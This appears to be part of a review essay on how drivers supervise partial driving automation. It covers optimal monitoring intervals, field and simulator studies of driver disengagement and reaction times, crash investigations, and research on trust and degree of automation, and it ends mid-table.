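### How often a supervisor should look

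The answer depends on how a failure does its harm. Suppose that the harm builds up steadily until someone notices. Each look costs c, which includes the effort and the interruption to other work. Failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each one costs d for every second that it goes unseen. If the supervisor looks every t seconds, looking costs c/t per second. A failure starts on average halfway between two looks, so it goes unseen for t/2 seconds. The total cost per second is

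c/t + λdt/2

and it is lowest when

t = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automatic heater in a pasteurisation plant fails once an hour and spoils milk until the operator notices. If one second of spoiled milk is as bad for her as having to look twice, the best interval between looks is √(2 × 3,600 / 2), or 60 seconds. If an engineer makes the heater 100 times more reliable, so that it fails once in 100 hours, the best interval is 600 seconds, and she should look a tenth as often.

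The operator loses little if her interval between looks is somewhat off. With one failure an hour, looking every minute gives a total loss of 120 units an hour, half from the looks and half from the milk. Looking every 30 seconds or every two minutes raises the loss by 25%, to 150. For a machine of this kind, an operator who watches less as her trust grows is well calibrated, and she doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely.

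A drift towards a barrier does its harm differently. The driver has T seconds in which to notice it. If he does, it costs nothing, and if he doesn't, it costs C. Looking more often than every T seconds gains him nothing. If he looks every t seconds, where t is longer than T, the chance that a look falls within those T seconds is T/t. The total cost per second is

c/t + λC(1 − T/t) = λC + (c − λCT)/t

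The interval t appears only in the last term. If λCT is greater than c, that term is negative, and shortening the interval lowers the cost until t reaches T. If λCT is less than c, the term is positive, and the cost is lowest with no looks at all.

Suppose, again for illustration, that lane centring fails critically once in 500 hours, that the driver must notice a failure within 2 seconds to have time to steer, that a crash costs $1 million, and that a look costs a tenth of a cent. Then λCT is about $1.11, more than 1,000 times the cost of a look, so he should look every 2 seconds, which costs $1.80 an hour. Looking every 4 seconds would save 90 cents an hour, but he would notice half the failures too late, at an expected cost of $1,000 an hour.

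If the car becomes 100 times more reliable, as the heater did, it fails critically once in 50,000 hours. λCT is then about 1.1 cents, still 11 times the cost of a look, so the driver should keep looking every 2 seconds. With these numbers, not looking becomes cheaper only when the car fails less than once in about 556,000 hours. The driver cannot learn from his own experience that the car is this reliable, because by the rule of three he would need nearly 1.7 million hours without a failure.

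A hundredfold improvement in reliability justifies checking the heater a tenth as often, but it doesn't justify watching the road any less. In most of the models, trust rises gradually with good experience. Such trust is a reasonable guide for the plant operator but a poor one for the driver, because each small reduction in watching seems to have no consequences until a failure happens while the driver is looking away.

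Both calculations assume that a look is instantaneous and always reveals a failure, that failures arrive at a steady rate, and that the supervisor knows all the quantities. Real looks are less dependable, which is a reason to look longer as well as often. A look also probably takes more effort late in a dull hour than at the start. In the example, the effort would have to be over 1,000 times greater before the best policy changed, but people may be unable to keep up such a schedule no matter how much it would benefit them.

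The time available also varies with the road. On an empty, straight motorway, the driver may have ten seconds to notice some failures, and he could reasonably look away for longer than he would beside a barrier. How long he looks away should therefore depend on the time he has to notice a failure, and hardly at all on the car's reliability. Guidelines for in-car devices also limit how long drivers look away. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends that drivers be able to complete a task on a device with glances of 2 seconds or less, and 12 seconds of glances in total.

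### Watching over weeks of use

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied whether drivers stay attentive as they get used to a system. They lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring, and cameras recorded every trip. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, compared with driving by hand. Adaptive cruise control alone did not have this effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that ran the trial with university researchers, reported that signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start.

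*Rinse and repeat* added two groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table gives the percentage of time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, setting the navigation, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
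| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B did other tasks less with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but by the end they did them more. Group C spent about a third of the time on other tasks from the start. With Pilot Assist, the average time spent on such tasks at a stretch rose from 5.9 to 20.3 seconds in group B and was 18 or 19 seconds in group C throughout. Drivers can watch the road during some of these tasks, such as eating a sandwich, so these stretches are not 20-second looks away. But they are long compared with the couple of seconds a driver may have to correct a drift.

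Some of these figures are based on little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's rise to 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist, shared among ten people. Almost all of it was eating, grooming and similar tasks, while their use of phones and the car's controls fell. In group A, the combined rise in all these tasks was not statistically significant, but the rise in taking both hands off the wheel was. The ten drivers in the 2021 article were an earlier version of group A, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

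The groups differed in other ways too. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups, first to keep the steering active in more places and later to make the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers' training emphasized the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. Group C also drove about twice as far. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C may have become distracted so early because its members drove a lot on roads where the system performs well. The difference in training could explain this equally well.

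Drivers also chose when to use the system, so the comparison with driving by hand does not show that the automation caused the distraction. Someone may switch on Pilot Assist in order to eat breakfast. Drivers used the automation slightly less in the second half of the trial, and they may have kept it for the easy stretches, where looking away seemed safe. Whether the automation caused the distraction matters less for calibration, because a driver who switches on lane centring in order to eat is relying on it to watch the road.

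In a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 45 people drove the same city commute five times over about two weeks, using Level 2 automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a known limit five times in each drive and prompted them to take over with four seconds' notice.

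In both groups, drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, from the first drive to the last. The timing of the glances changed a little. With perfect automation, long single glances became more common up to the fourth drive and less common in the fifth, perhaps because participants expected something to happen in the last session. The researchers did not test this pattern statistically. Drivers who had met the system's limits trusted it less and looked at the instrument panel more, but they did not look at the road more.

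The simulated car also had a monitor that warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds in any 30, so the stable 20% may reflect the monitor more than the drivers' trust. The same difficulty arises on the road, where an IIHS study followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They learned to answer its attention reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half, and they learned when they could do other things between reminders. Drivers can adapt to the monitor in this way without knowing when the car needs them.

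*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* found that over-reliance and complacency were common in interviews with 60 Australian drivers, which is consistent with the road trials. However, none of the recordings of drivers described here lasts longer than a month, and people keep their cars for years. Distraction may level off after the first weeks, as it may have done in group C, or it may keep growing until something frightens the driver.

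### What crash investigators found about attention

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a damaged crash cushion beside a motorway in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. According to the car's records, his hands had been off the wheel for about a third of the time since he switched Autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had been playing a game on his phone and gave distraction as part of the probable cause.

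The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, disagreed with the word "distracted". Its paper *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* argued that distraction takes someone away from a main task, and that this driver had probably stopped treating driving as his main task. The institute preferred to call him inattentive. Making phones less tempting in cars is the remedy for distraction, but if he had handed the job to Autopilot, he would probably have found something else to do without a phone.

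The two bodies also disagreed about the role of the driver's experience. The NTSB concluded that his familiarity with the car had not contributed to the crash, since he knew how to operate it. CIEHF replied that he may have trusted Autopilot too much because he was familiar with it. But according to documents that the NTSB released in 2020, he had told his wife that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. If so, he had already seen the failure that killed him happen at the same place, and he still did not keep watching.

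The most recent detailed findings concern two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers. In both, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise on ran into stationary vehicles at night. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

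The San Antonio driver was probably using the navigation screen. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reports that the car's driver-monitoring camera recorded him looking at the screen for the last five seconds, except for two glances at the road, each a fraction of a second long, about 3.6 seconds and 1.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 33 metres a second. He had ignored two alerts, each with a sound and a visual signal, in the previous 30 seconds.

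His two glances at the road came 2 seconds apart, which is how often the driver in the illustration above should look, but they didn't help him. The calculation assumes that any look reveals the failure, and a fraction of a second was evidently too short for him to recognise a stopped car in the dark and react. Some people have speculated that he was falling asleep, which would also explain why the glances didn't help.

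The driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk and speeding, and may have been looking at a phone she held out of the monitoring camera's view. The NTSB named overreliance on the automation as a factor in both crashes and, according to Skores, criticised the monitoring system for failing to detect glances away from the road. It is hard to say how much the automation contributed to the Philadelphia crash, since drunk drivers also hit stationary vehicles without it. BlueCruise may have contributed mostly by keeping the car in its lane long enough for her to stop paying attention altogether.

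Both Ford drivers had only minor injuries, and the three people who died were all in or beside the other vehicles. The calculation of looking intervals included all the harm from a crash in C, but a driver who considers only the danger to himself will use a smaller C and may decide he can look away more.

Crash reports cannot show how much looking away raises the risk of a crash, because they leave out the trips on which drivers looked away and arrived safely. If all drivers were busy with something else a third of the time, like group C with Pilot Assist, one crash in three would involve a busy driver even if being busy made no difference. The drivers in the Mountain View, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes all seem to have been busy, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, and often chooses those that may help it learn about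 automation.

Drivers' own accounts are not reliable either. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the car's data, investigators might have mistaken the crash for a case of overreliance. US rules do not require partial automation systems to record data in a crash, so in other cases investigators may have only the driver's word.

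NHTSA's own investigations of Tesla's software focus mainly on what the cars did. One, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while the software was on. Another, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, began with crashes in which the software didn't warn drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The investigations may establish how often the system fails and how much warning it gives, but so far they have added little to what is known about where the drivers were looking.

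### Does stated trust predict watching?

The loop described by Lee and See implies that people who report more trust in automation should watch it less, and some evidence supports this. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) tracked the gaze of 35 people in a driving simulator and found that those who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less often. The British government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, also concludes that inappropriate levels of trust reduced drivers' attention, and that drivers are less attentive with Level 2 systems than when driving by hand.

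*Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?* describes two studies in which a total of 132 people drove Level 2 cars on a public motorway. Their trust generally rose over time and was reflected in how much they used the automation. But drivers can use a system and still watch it closely.

In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any of the tasks, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general inclination to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this automation after each trial. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, and neither did its reliability.

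The kind of task was a better predictor of automation use than the aviators' ratings were. Each task came up 68 times (17 aviators, four trials each). The aviators turned to automation without a prompt 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking a target, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring the system. When a prompt suggested automation, they were more likely to accept it if their workload was high. Ranes and colleagues call the lack of a link between ratings and use a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that ratings alone cannot predict what aviators will do.

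The result is weaker evidence against a link between trust and use than it first appears. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Five minutes is also little time to learn whether an aid is 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators scored better the more they used the automation, so even those who doubted it had a good reason to switch it on.

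For the driver, the main limitation is that the report measures reliance by how long the automation was on. Ranes and colleagues also recorded the aviators' eye movements but did not include them in this analysis. Those data could show whether trust ratings predict how closely the aviators watched the automation, even though the ratings don't predict how long they used it.

In the Munich simulator, the less trusting group looked more at the instrument panel but no more at the road, so whether trust predicted watching depends on what counts as watching. The panel shows whether the automation is on and whether it is signaling the driver to step in. A distrustful driver therefore has good reason to check it, but it doesn't show a stopped car that the automation has missed.

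Trust may also affect how closely drivers watch only when they have a choice. An alarm that sounds after five seconds of looking away makes trusting and distrusting drivers behave more alike, as does a dull, empty road with nothing else to do. A message from a friend can draw the eyes of even a driver who trusts the car very little. Trust ratings should therefore predict gaze best when drivers are free to look away and have a moderately good reason to. A simulator with a tablet fits those conditions better than some commutes do.

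Measuring trust can also change reliance. Torner (2023), in *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, had 118 people identify drones in images with an automated aid, and varied how often they had to rate their trust in it. Those who gave ratings during the task relied on the aid more, and reported more trust in it afterwards, than those who did not. Response times did not differ between the two groups. Torner concludes that such ratings are unsuitable for research meant to measure trust without influencing reliance.

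This is a problem for the trial-based models, because researchers often fitted them to ratings that people gave after every trial. If rating an aid makes people rely on it more, those people relied on it somewhat more than they otherwise would have, and drivers who aren't asked for ratings may behave differently. In a car, a question about trust might instead reduce reliance, because it could remind the driver to look up. Researchers could test this by asking only some drivers for ratings during a long supervised drive and comparing where the two groups look.

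## The first critical failure

A driver can be watching the road when his car makes a mistake and still fail to correct it. The calculation of looking intervals assumed that a driver who notices a failure in time will act on it, but he also has to realise that the car won't act, and then move his hands or feet before the time runs out.

In trial experiments, people can usually learn from a failure on one trial before they have to act on that knowledge in the next. On the road, a driver first learns that lane centring can drift towards a barrier from the same drift that he has to correct.

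The equations follow the order of events in a trial, so they change trust only after the outcome. Suppose two drivers start with α = 200 and β = 50 and see 200 successes, each adding 20 to α. A failure then adds 50 to β for one driver and 500 for the other. The Beta model gives both a trust of 0.99 until the failure is over, including while the car is drifting, and 0.98 and 0.88 afterward. Researchers have worked hard to estimate how much weight people give to failures, but that weight has no effect on how a driver handles his first one. His response depends on his trust beforehand, which the models put near its peak after a long faultless run.

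### The time available

Suppose that a driver is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second, when the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry 100 metres away. If he brakes hard, at 8 m/s², he needs 58 metres to stop. He can therefore travel 42 metres before he starts to brake, which takes about 1.4 seconds. For a distance d, a speed v and a braking rate a, the time available is

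time before braking must begin = d/v − v/(2a)

If he starts braking Δt seconds later than this, he hits the lorry at √(2avΔt). That is 56 km/h if he is half a second late and 80 km/h if he is a full second late. The table shows how the time available shrinks as speed increases when the object is 100 metres away.

| Speed | Time before braking must begin | Impact speed if braking begins after 2 seconds |
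|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 3.9 s | No impact |
| 90 km/h | 2.4 s | No impact |
| 110 km/h | 1.4 s | 64 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 0.5 s | 106 km/h |

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, estimate that a person driving manually takes 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to brake in a sudden emergency. At 110 km/h, such a driver would just manage to stop. They also cite an experiment in which drivers using cruise control and lane centring took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than drivers without automation, when their car did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Adding the two ranges gives a crude estimate of 1.8 to 2.8 seconds, and impact speeds of 53 to 95 km/h. In another study they cite, however, drivers who had experience with the system and knew its limits could brake about as quickly as drivers without automation.

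The driver might also steer around the lorry if the next lane is clear. Either way, the driver has 1.4 seconds to notice the lorry, decide what to do and start doing it.

### Eyes on the hazard

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of what drivers do in this situation. Its three experiments, on a Swedish test track, involved 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo and supervised special software that very reliably steered and kept its distance from a robot-controlled car ahead, at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it.

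At 70 km/h, a driver three seconds from the object has about 1.8 seconds before they must brake hard. The drivers could also see the object earlier, from a bend about 14 seconds before they would reach it, until the lead car hid it again.

In the first experiment, the Volvo braked for the object on its own, so nobody could crash. The experimenters told the 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole route but asked them to supervise it. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

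In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. It reminded drivers to watch the road when they looked away too long, and reminded some to hold the wheel as well. Drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise and the car's limitations. Those in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom. The training explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and used videos to show how to respond to them.

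| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Watch the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Watch the road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Watch the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the conflict, drivers in these two experiments looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first. But seven of the nine people who crashed after reminders to hold the wheel had their hands on it.

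The groups are too small to show whether any of the measures reduced crashes. An experiment would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a measure that halved the crash rate. Even the overall crash rate is uncertain, since 21 crashes among 76 drivers are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues report that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object, which simplifies the result a little. In the third experiment, about 6 of the 9 drivers who looked away at some point in the last five seconds crashed, compared with about 10 of the 51 who kept their eyes on the road throughout. Looking away therefore still mattered a great deal, but a rule about how often to look would not have helped the 10 who crashed without looking away.

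No group drove the route by hand, so the experiments can't show how many drivers would have hit the object without automation. The crashes don't seem to come from people choosing to run over a rubbish bag instead of swerving, because 8 of 30 drivers (27%) hit the inflatable car and 13 of 46 (28%) hit the bag. A better objection is that the drivers knew they were in an experiment. Two test leaders rode with them, one as a backup driver, and the track had no other traffic. Some drivers said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. On a real motorway, fear might make people act sooner, though they would also have had far longer than 30 minutes to get used to the car.

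### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues explain the crashes by an expectation mismatch, in which drivers see the hazard but do not act because they expect the car to handle it. Of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this".

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has usually waited too long to stop it himself. In the first experiment, the car started braking two seconds before it would have hit the object. Suppose a driver at 70 km/h expects his car to brake at that point, and it doesn't. Hard braking has to begin 1.2 seconds before impact, so he has 0.8 seconds to react, the fastest time in Paula and colleagues' range for a surprised driver. If he takes 1.3 seconds, he hits the object at about 46 km/h. Automatic braking can safely start so late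 because a computer reacts quickly.

The drivers' reasons for trusting the car also show how a good record can mislead. Some said that it had kept its lane and distance well and had never felt unsafe. But the lane had been clear for 30 minutes, so they had not seen how the car handled stationary objects. In a model with a single trust value, good lane keeping would likewise raise trust in how the car handles stationary objects.

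Training should have corrected this, since it told drivers explicitly that the car would not detect such objects. Most drivers had attended the training between a day and two weeks before the drive. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of good driving by the car may override what people learned in training.

Drivers in the second experiment had seen the car fail before they reached the bag. Halfway through the drive, it drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Drivers who waited may have taken this as evidence that the car corrects its own mistakes.

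### Which drivers crashed

After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who didn't. This large difference fits the idea that trust stopped people from acting.

But the drivers gave these ratings after the event. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car may say he trusted the automation because that explains why he did nothing, and someone who swerved may remember more doubt than he felt. Ratings taken before the conflict would be better evidence. The ratings of those who avoided a crash also varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.1 points), so some of them probably trusted the car as much as those who crashed. High trust therefore seems to have made a crash more likely but not inevitable.

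Behaviour during the drive may be a better guide. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, re-examined the recordings of 54 of the drivers and found three signs that preceded a crash. Some of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead, some had fixed their gaze unusually narrowly on the centre of the road, and some had been slow to look up after a reminder.

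Either of the first two signs can mean that a driver isn't taking in the scene, even though they seem to contradict each other. A driver who stares at the middle of the road for minutes may have stopped looking for hazards, but he would score very well on a measure that counts only time with eyes on the road.

An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at separating the drivers who crashed from the rest. Fifty-four drivers is a small sample for choosing measures and cut-offs, so the result would be more convincing if the algorithm did equally well with new drivers. The algorithm could run in any car that tracks the driver's eyes and, unlike the models of trust, needs no trust ratings or record of the car's successes. It directly estimates who would fail to respond, which is what a safety engineer wants to know.

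Suppose such an algorithm correctly classified 90% of the drivers who would crash and 90% of those who wouldn't. If 28 in 100 drivers would crash when the car failed, it would flag about 25 of them, along with about 7 who would have coped. That is a good result for a warning system, but the other three drivers who would crash would get no warning.

### Acting at once and still being late

Expectations aren't the only problem. Paula and colleagues studied a failure that drivers responded to almost immediately. The researchers wanted to give reaction times to expert witnesses, who have to tell courts whether a driver could have avoided a crash.

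Thirty-two participants used a Level 2 system in a driving simulator. It drove without error for 8.7 kilometres on a country road, then entered a bend it could not follow without exceeding the sideways force that regulations allow such systems. The car ran wide, into the path of an oncoming vehicle 2.75 seconds away. The warning to take over appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the centre line. When Paula and colleagues drove production cars from Volkswagen and Tesla, the warning had appeared later, about a second after the crossing.

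All 31 people who had the system on crossed the line. The remaining participant, who reported little confidence in such systems, was the only one to take control in time and steered through the bend by hand. Yet by the usual standard, this person undertrusted the system, which had worked perfectly for 8.7 kilometres.

The 31 did not wait to see whether the car would correct itself. On average, they took 0.37 seconds after the crossing to start moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and 0.65 seconds to turn it as far as they needed. They spent 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane, which left less than a second to spare. Twenty-nine of them had no hands on the wheel when the car crossed the line. Paula and colleagues estimate that a steering reaction takes 1.18 to 1.74 seconds with the automation on and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds when driving by hand.

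Those estimates come from different experiments, but Paula and colleagues also describe one that compared the two conditions directly. A sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers using automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for drivers steering by hand.

The second failure in Paula and colleagues' simulator was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. It happened with a lorry close behind, so the right response was to press the accelerator, which overrides the brakes. Only seven of the 32 participants did so before the car stopped. Nine did nothing, seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator but never pressed it. Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet based on the manufacturers' manuals, which explained how to override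 the braking, but they did no better than the others.

Drivers have practised steering back into their lane for years, and in the bend nearly everybody did it immediately, but few have ever had to accelerate while a collision warning is sounding. Even the seven who managed it took 0.8 seconds on average to move their foot and a further 1.1 seconds to press the pedal, and some hesitated between pedals. A driver who distrusts the car and watches it closely may still not know what to do when it brakes for no reason.

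Each participant experienced both failures on one continuous drive. Half of them met the failure at the bend first, so they already had reason to doubt the car when the phantom braking happened. If a first failure makes people more alert, the phantom braking results may be slightly better than they would be for drivers who hadn't yet seen the car fail.

### An aid that disappears and an aid that is wrong

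What people do in a first failure also depends on whether the automation stops giving advice or gives bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared these two kinds of failure in a simulated process-control task. An aid helped participants diagnose faults and was right on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, it disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

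In earlier comparisons, people may have handled one kind of error better simply because they had met it more often than the other and so expected it. This design avoids that flaw by giving each group a single error that it had no reason to expect.

While the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and found the work easier. Both errors removed some of these benefits, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output without checking it. They interpret the longer times and somewhat lower accuracy of people whose aid disappeared as a sign of complacency.

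Lane centring that switches itself off with a chime resembles missing advice, because the driver knows that he has to steer. Lane centring that follows an old road marking towards a barrier resembles wrong advice. A car that fails to detect a stopped lorry is harder to classify. It gives no advice about the lorry, but it keeps driving at the same speed, which the driver may read as a sign that the way is clear. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments seem to have read it that way. If so, a missed object is more like wrong advice than missing advice, because nothing prompts the driver to think for himself.

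The comparison may come out differently on the road. A plant operator who takes longer because her aid has disappeared can still reach the right diagnosis. For a driver with 1.4 seconds to react, the delay may cause a crash. If automated steering disengages halfway round a bend, a clear alert helps only if the driver can reach the wheel in time.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If automation makes people slower or less accurate when it fails, more automation might make the problem worse. A machine's degree of automation is the amount of work it takes over from people. The degree rises as the machine takes on more of the steps of collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or does more of the work within one step. A system that steers the car has a higher degree of automation than one that warns the driver when the car is leaving its lane.

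Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the view that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works and worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote.

For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means it always got worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed. People also tended to know less about what was going on at higher degrees of automation (−0.29). Both performance correlations were stronger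 in the experiments that compared machines that only inform people with machines that also choose an action, at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure.

These averages are less solid than they look. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 comes from an even smaller number. Most of the experiments used students as participants. Failure here also meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, as when the aid disappeared in the process-control experiment. We can infer little from this about a car that drives towards an obstacle while its automation still appears to work.

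Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer guided the crews through operating procedures at four degrees of automation. During the procedures, a pressure relief valve stuck open. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse and were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning advise against applying the lumberjack effect to complex workplaces based on results from simple laboratory tasks.

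Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed, not the automation. A computer that helps a crew deal with faults in the plant could well be more useful when it does more, as long as the computer itself keeps working. They also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They pointed out that the crews reported feeling less in touch with the process at higher degrees of automation, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect on performance.

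Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last point by adding data from two more scenarios. By their calculation, this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none on response time or performance. They gave the crews' opinions little weight, since people may dislike automation merely because it is unfamiliar. On the measure of awareness, they argued that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout each scenario, so knowing which readings mattered was part of handling it.

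Another critic noted that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so crews could hardly have been surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious and that crews differed widely in whether and when they found it. That shows the task stayed difficult, but a crew can struggle with a fault it expects. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about how trained crews manage a recurring problem but weak evidence about a first failure.

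Drivers have more in common with the students in the meta-analysis than with the crews, because they usually have little training in supervising automation and no colleagues to help them. But neither the students nor the crews had to respond within a second or two. The crosswind experiment is closer to that situation, and its drivers took almost twice as long to steer with automation as without it. It compared only two conditions, though, so it can't show whether each further step in automation adds to the delay. Most of the harm may come as soon as drivers can take their hands off the wheel.

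### From trust to seconds

To predict whether a driver will survive a first failure, a model must estimate how quickly he will brake. At 110 km/h with a lorry 100 metres ahead, he has about 1.4 seconds to look, conclude that the car won't act, and reach the brake. Trust probably affects how long the first two steps take, but it has much less effect on the third, which depends on where his feet are and whether he knows what to do.

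Suppose these times are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. He starts braking after 1.2 seconds and stops short of the lorry. If greater trust makes him wait another 0.4 seconds, he hits the lorry at about 39 km/h. We can't use the models of trust to calculate how much higher his trust would have to be for that to happen, because they predict ratings or choices and don't convert ratings into delays. Guo and Yang's Beta model predicted ratings fairly closely, but nobody can tell whether its typical error corresponds to a hundredth of a second or half a second.

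Even if somebody estimates the conversion, it may not be very reliable. According to slides from an event at the US National Academies, trust and reliance often correlate only weakly. In an emergency, a driver's reliance on the car is how long he lets it keep driving.

Experimenters would also have to collect the data differently. In Guo and Yang's drone experiment, each participant gave 100 trust ratings, enough to fit a model to one person. A driver can have only one first critical failure, so each participant gives one response, and experimenters can't repeat the event to see whether a slow reaction was typical. Measuring several hundred drivers' trust just before the failure and their response delay just after it could show how the two are related on average, but predictions for any one driver would still have a wide margin of error.

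## Trust and monitoring after a failure

A driver who gets through his car's first serious failure usually keeps using the car, perhaps on the same trip. Trial-based models are best suited to this stage. They predict that his trust will drop immediately and recover as the car keeps working, but they leave out how closely he watches the road in the meantime, which largely determines whether he will catch the next failure.

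### A swerve into the next lane

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust and gaze before and after a failure in a continuous drive. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving each made three simulated drives of about 15 minutes on the same stretch of motorway. The car drove itself at Level 3. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet, but the experimenters told them they were still responsible for safety. Eight times in each drive, they heard the question "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" and answered from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

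On the first drive the sun shone and the car drove well. The second drive was riskier in three ways. It rained heavily and visibility was low, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount afterwards.)

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
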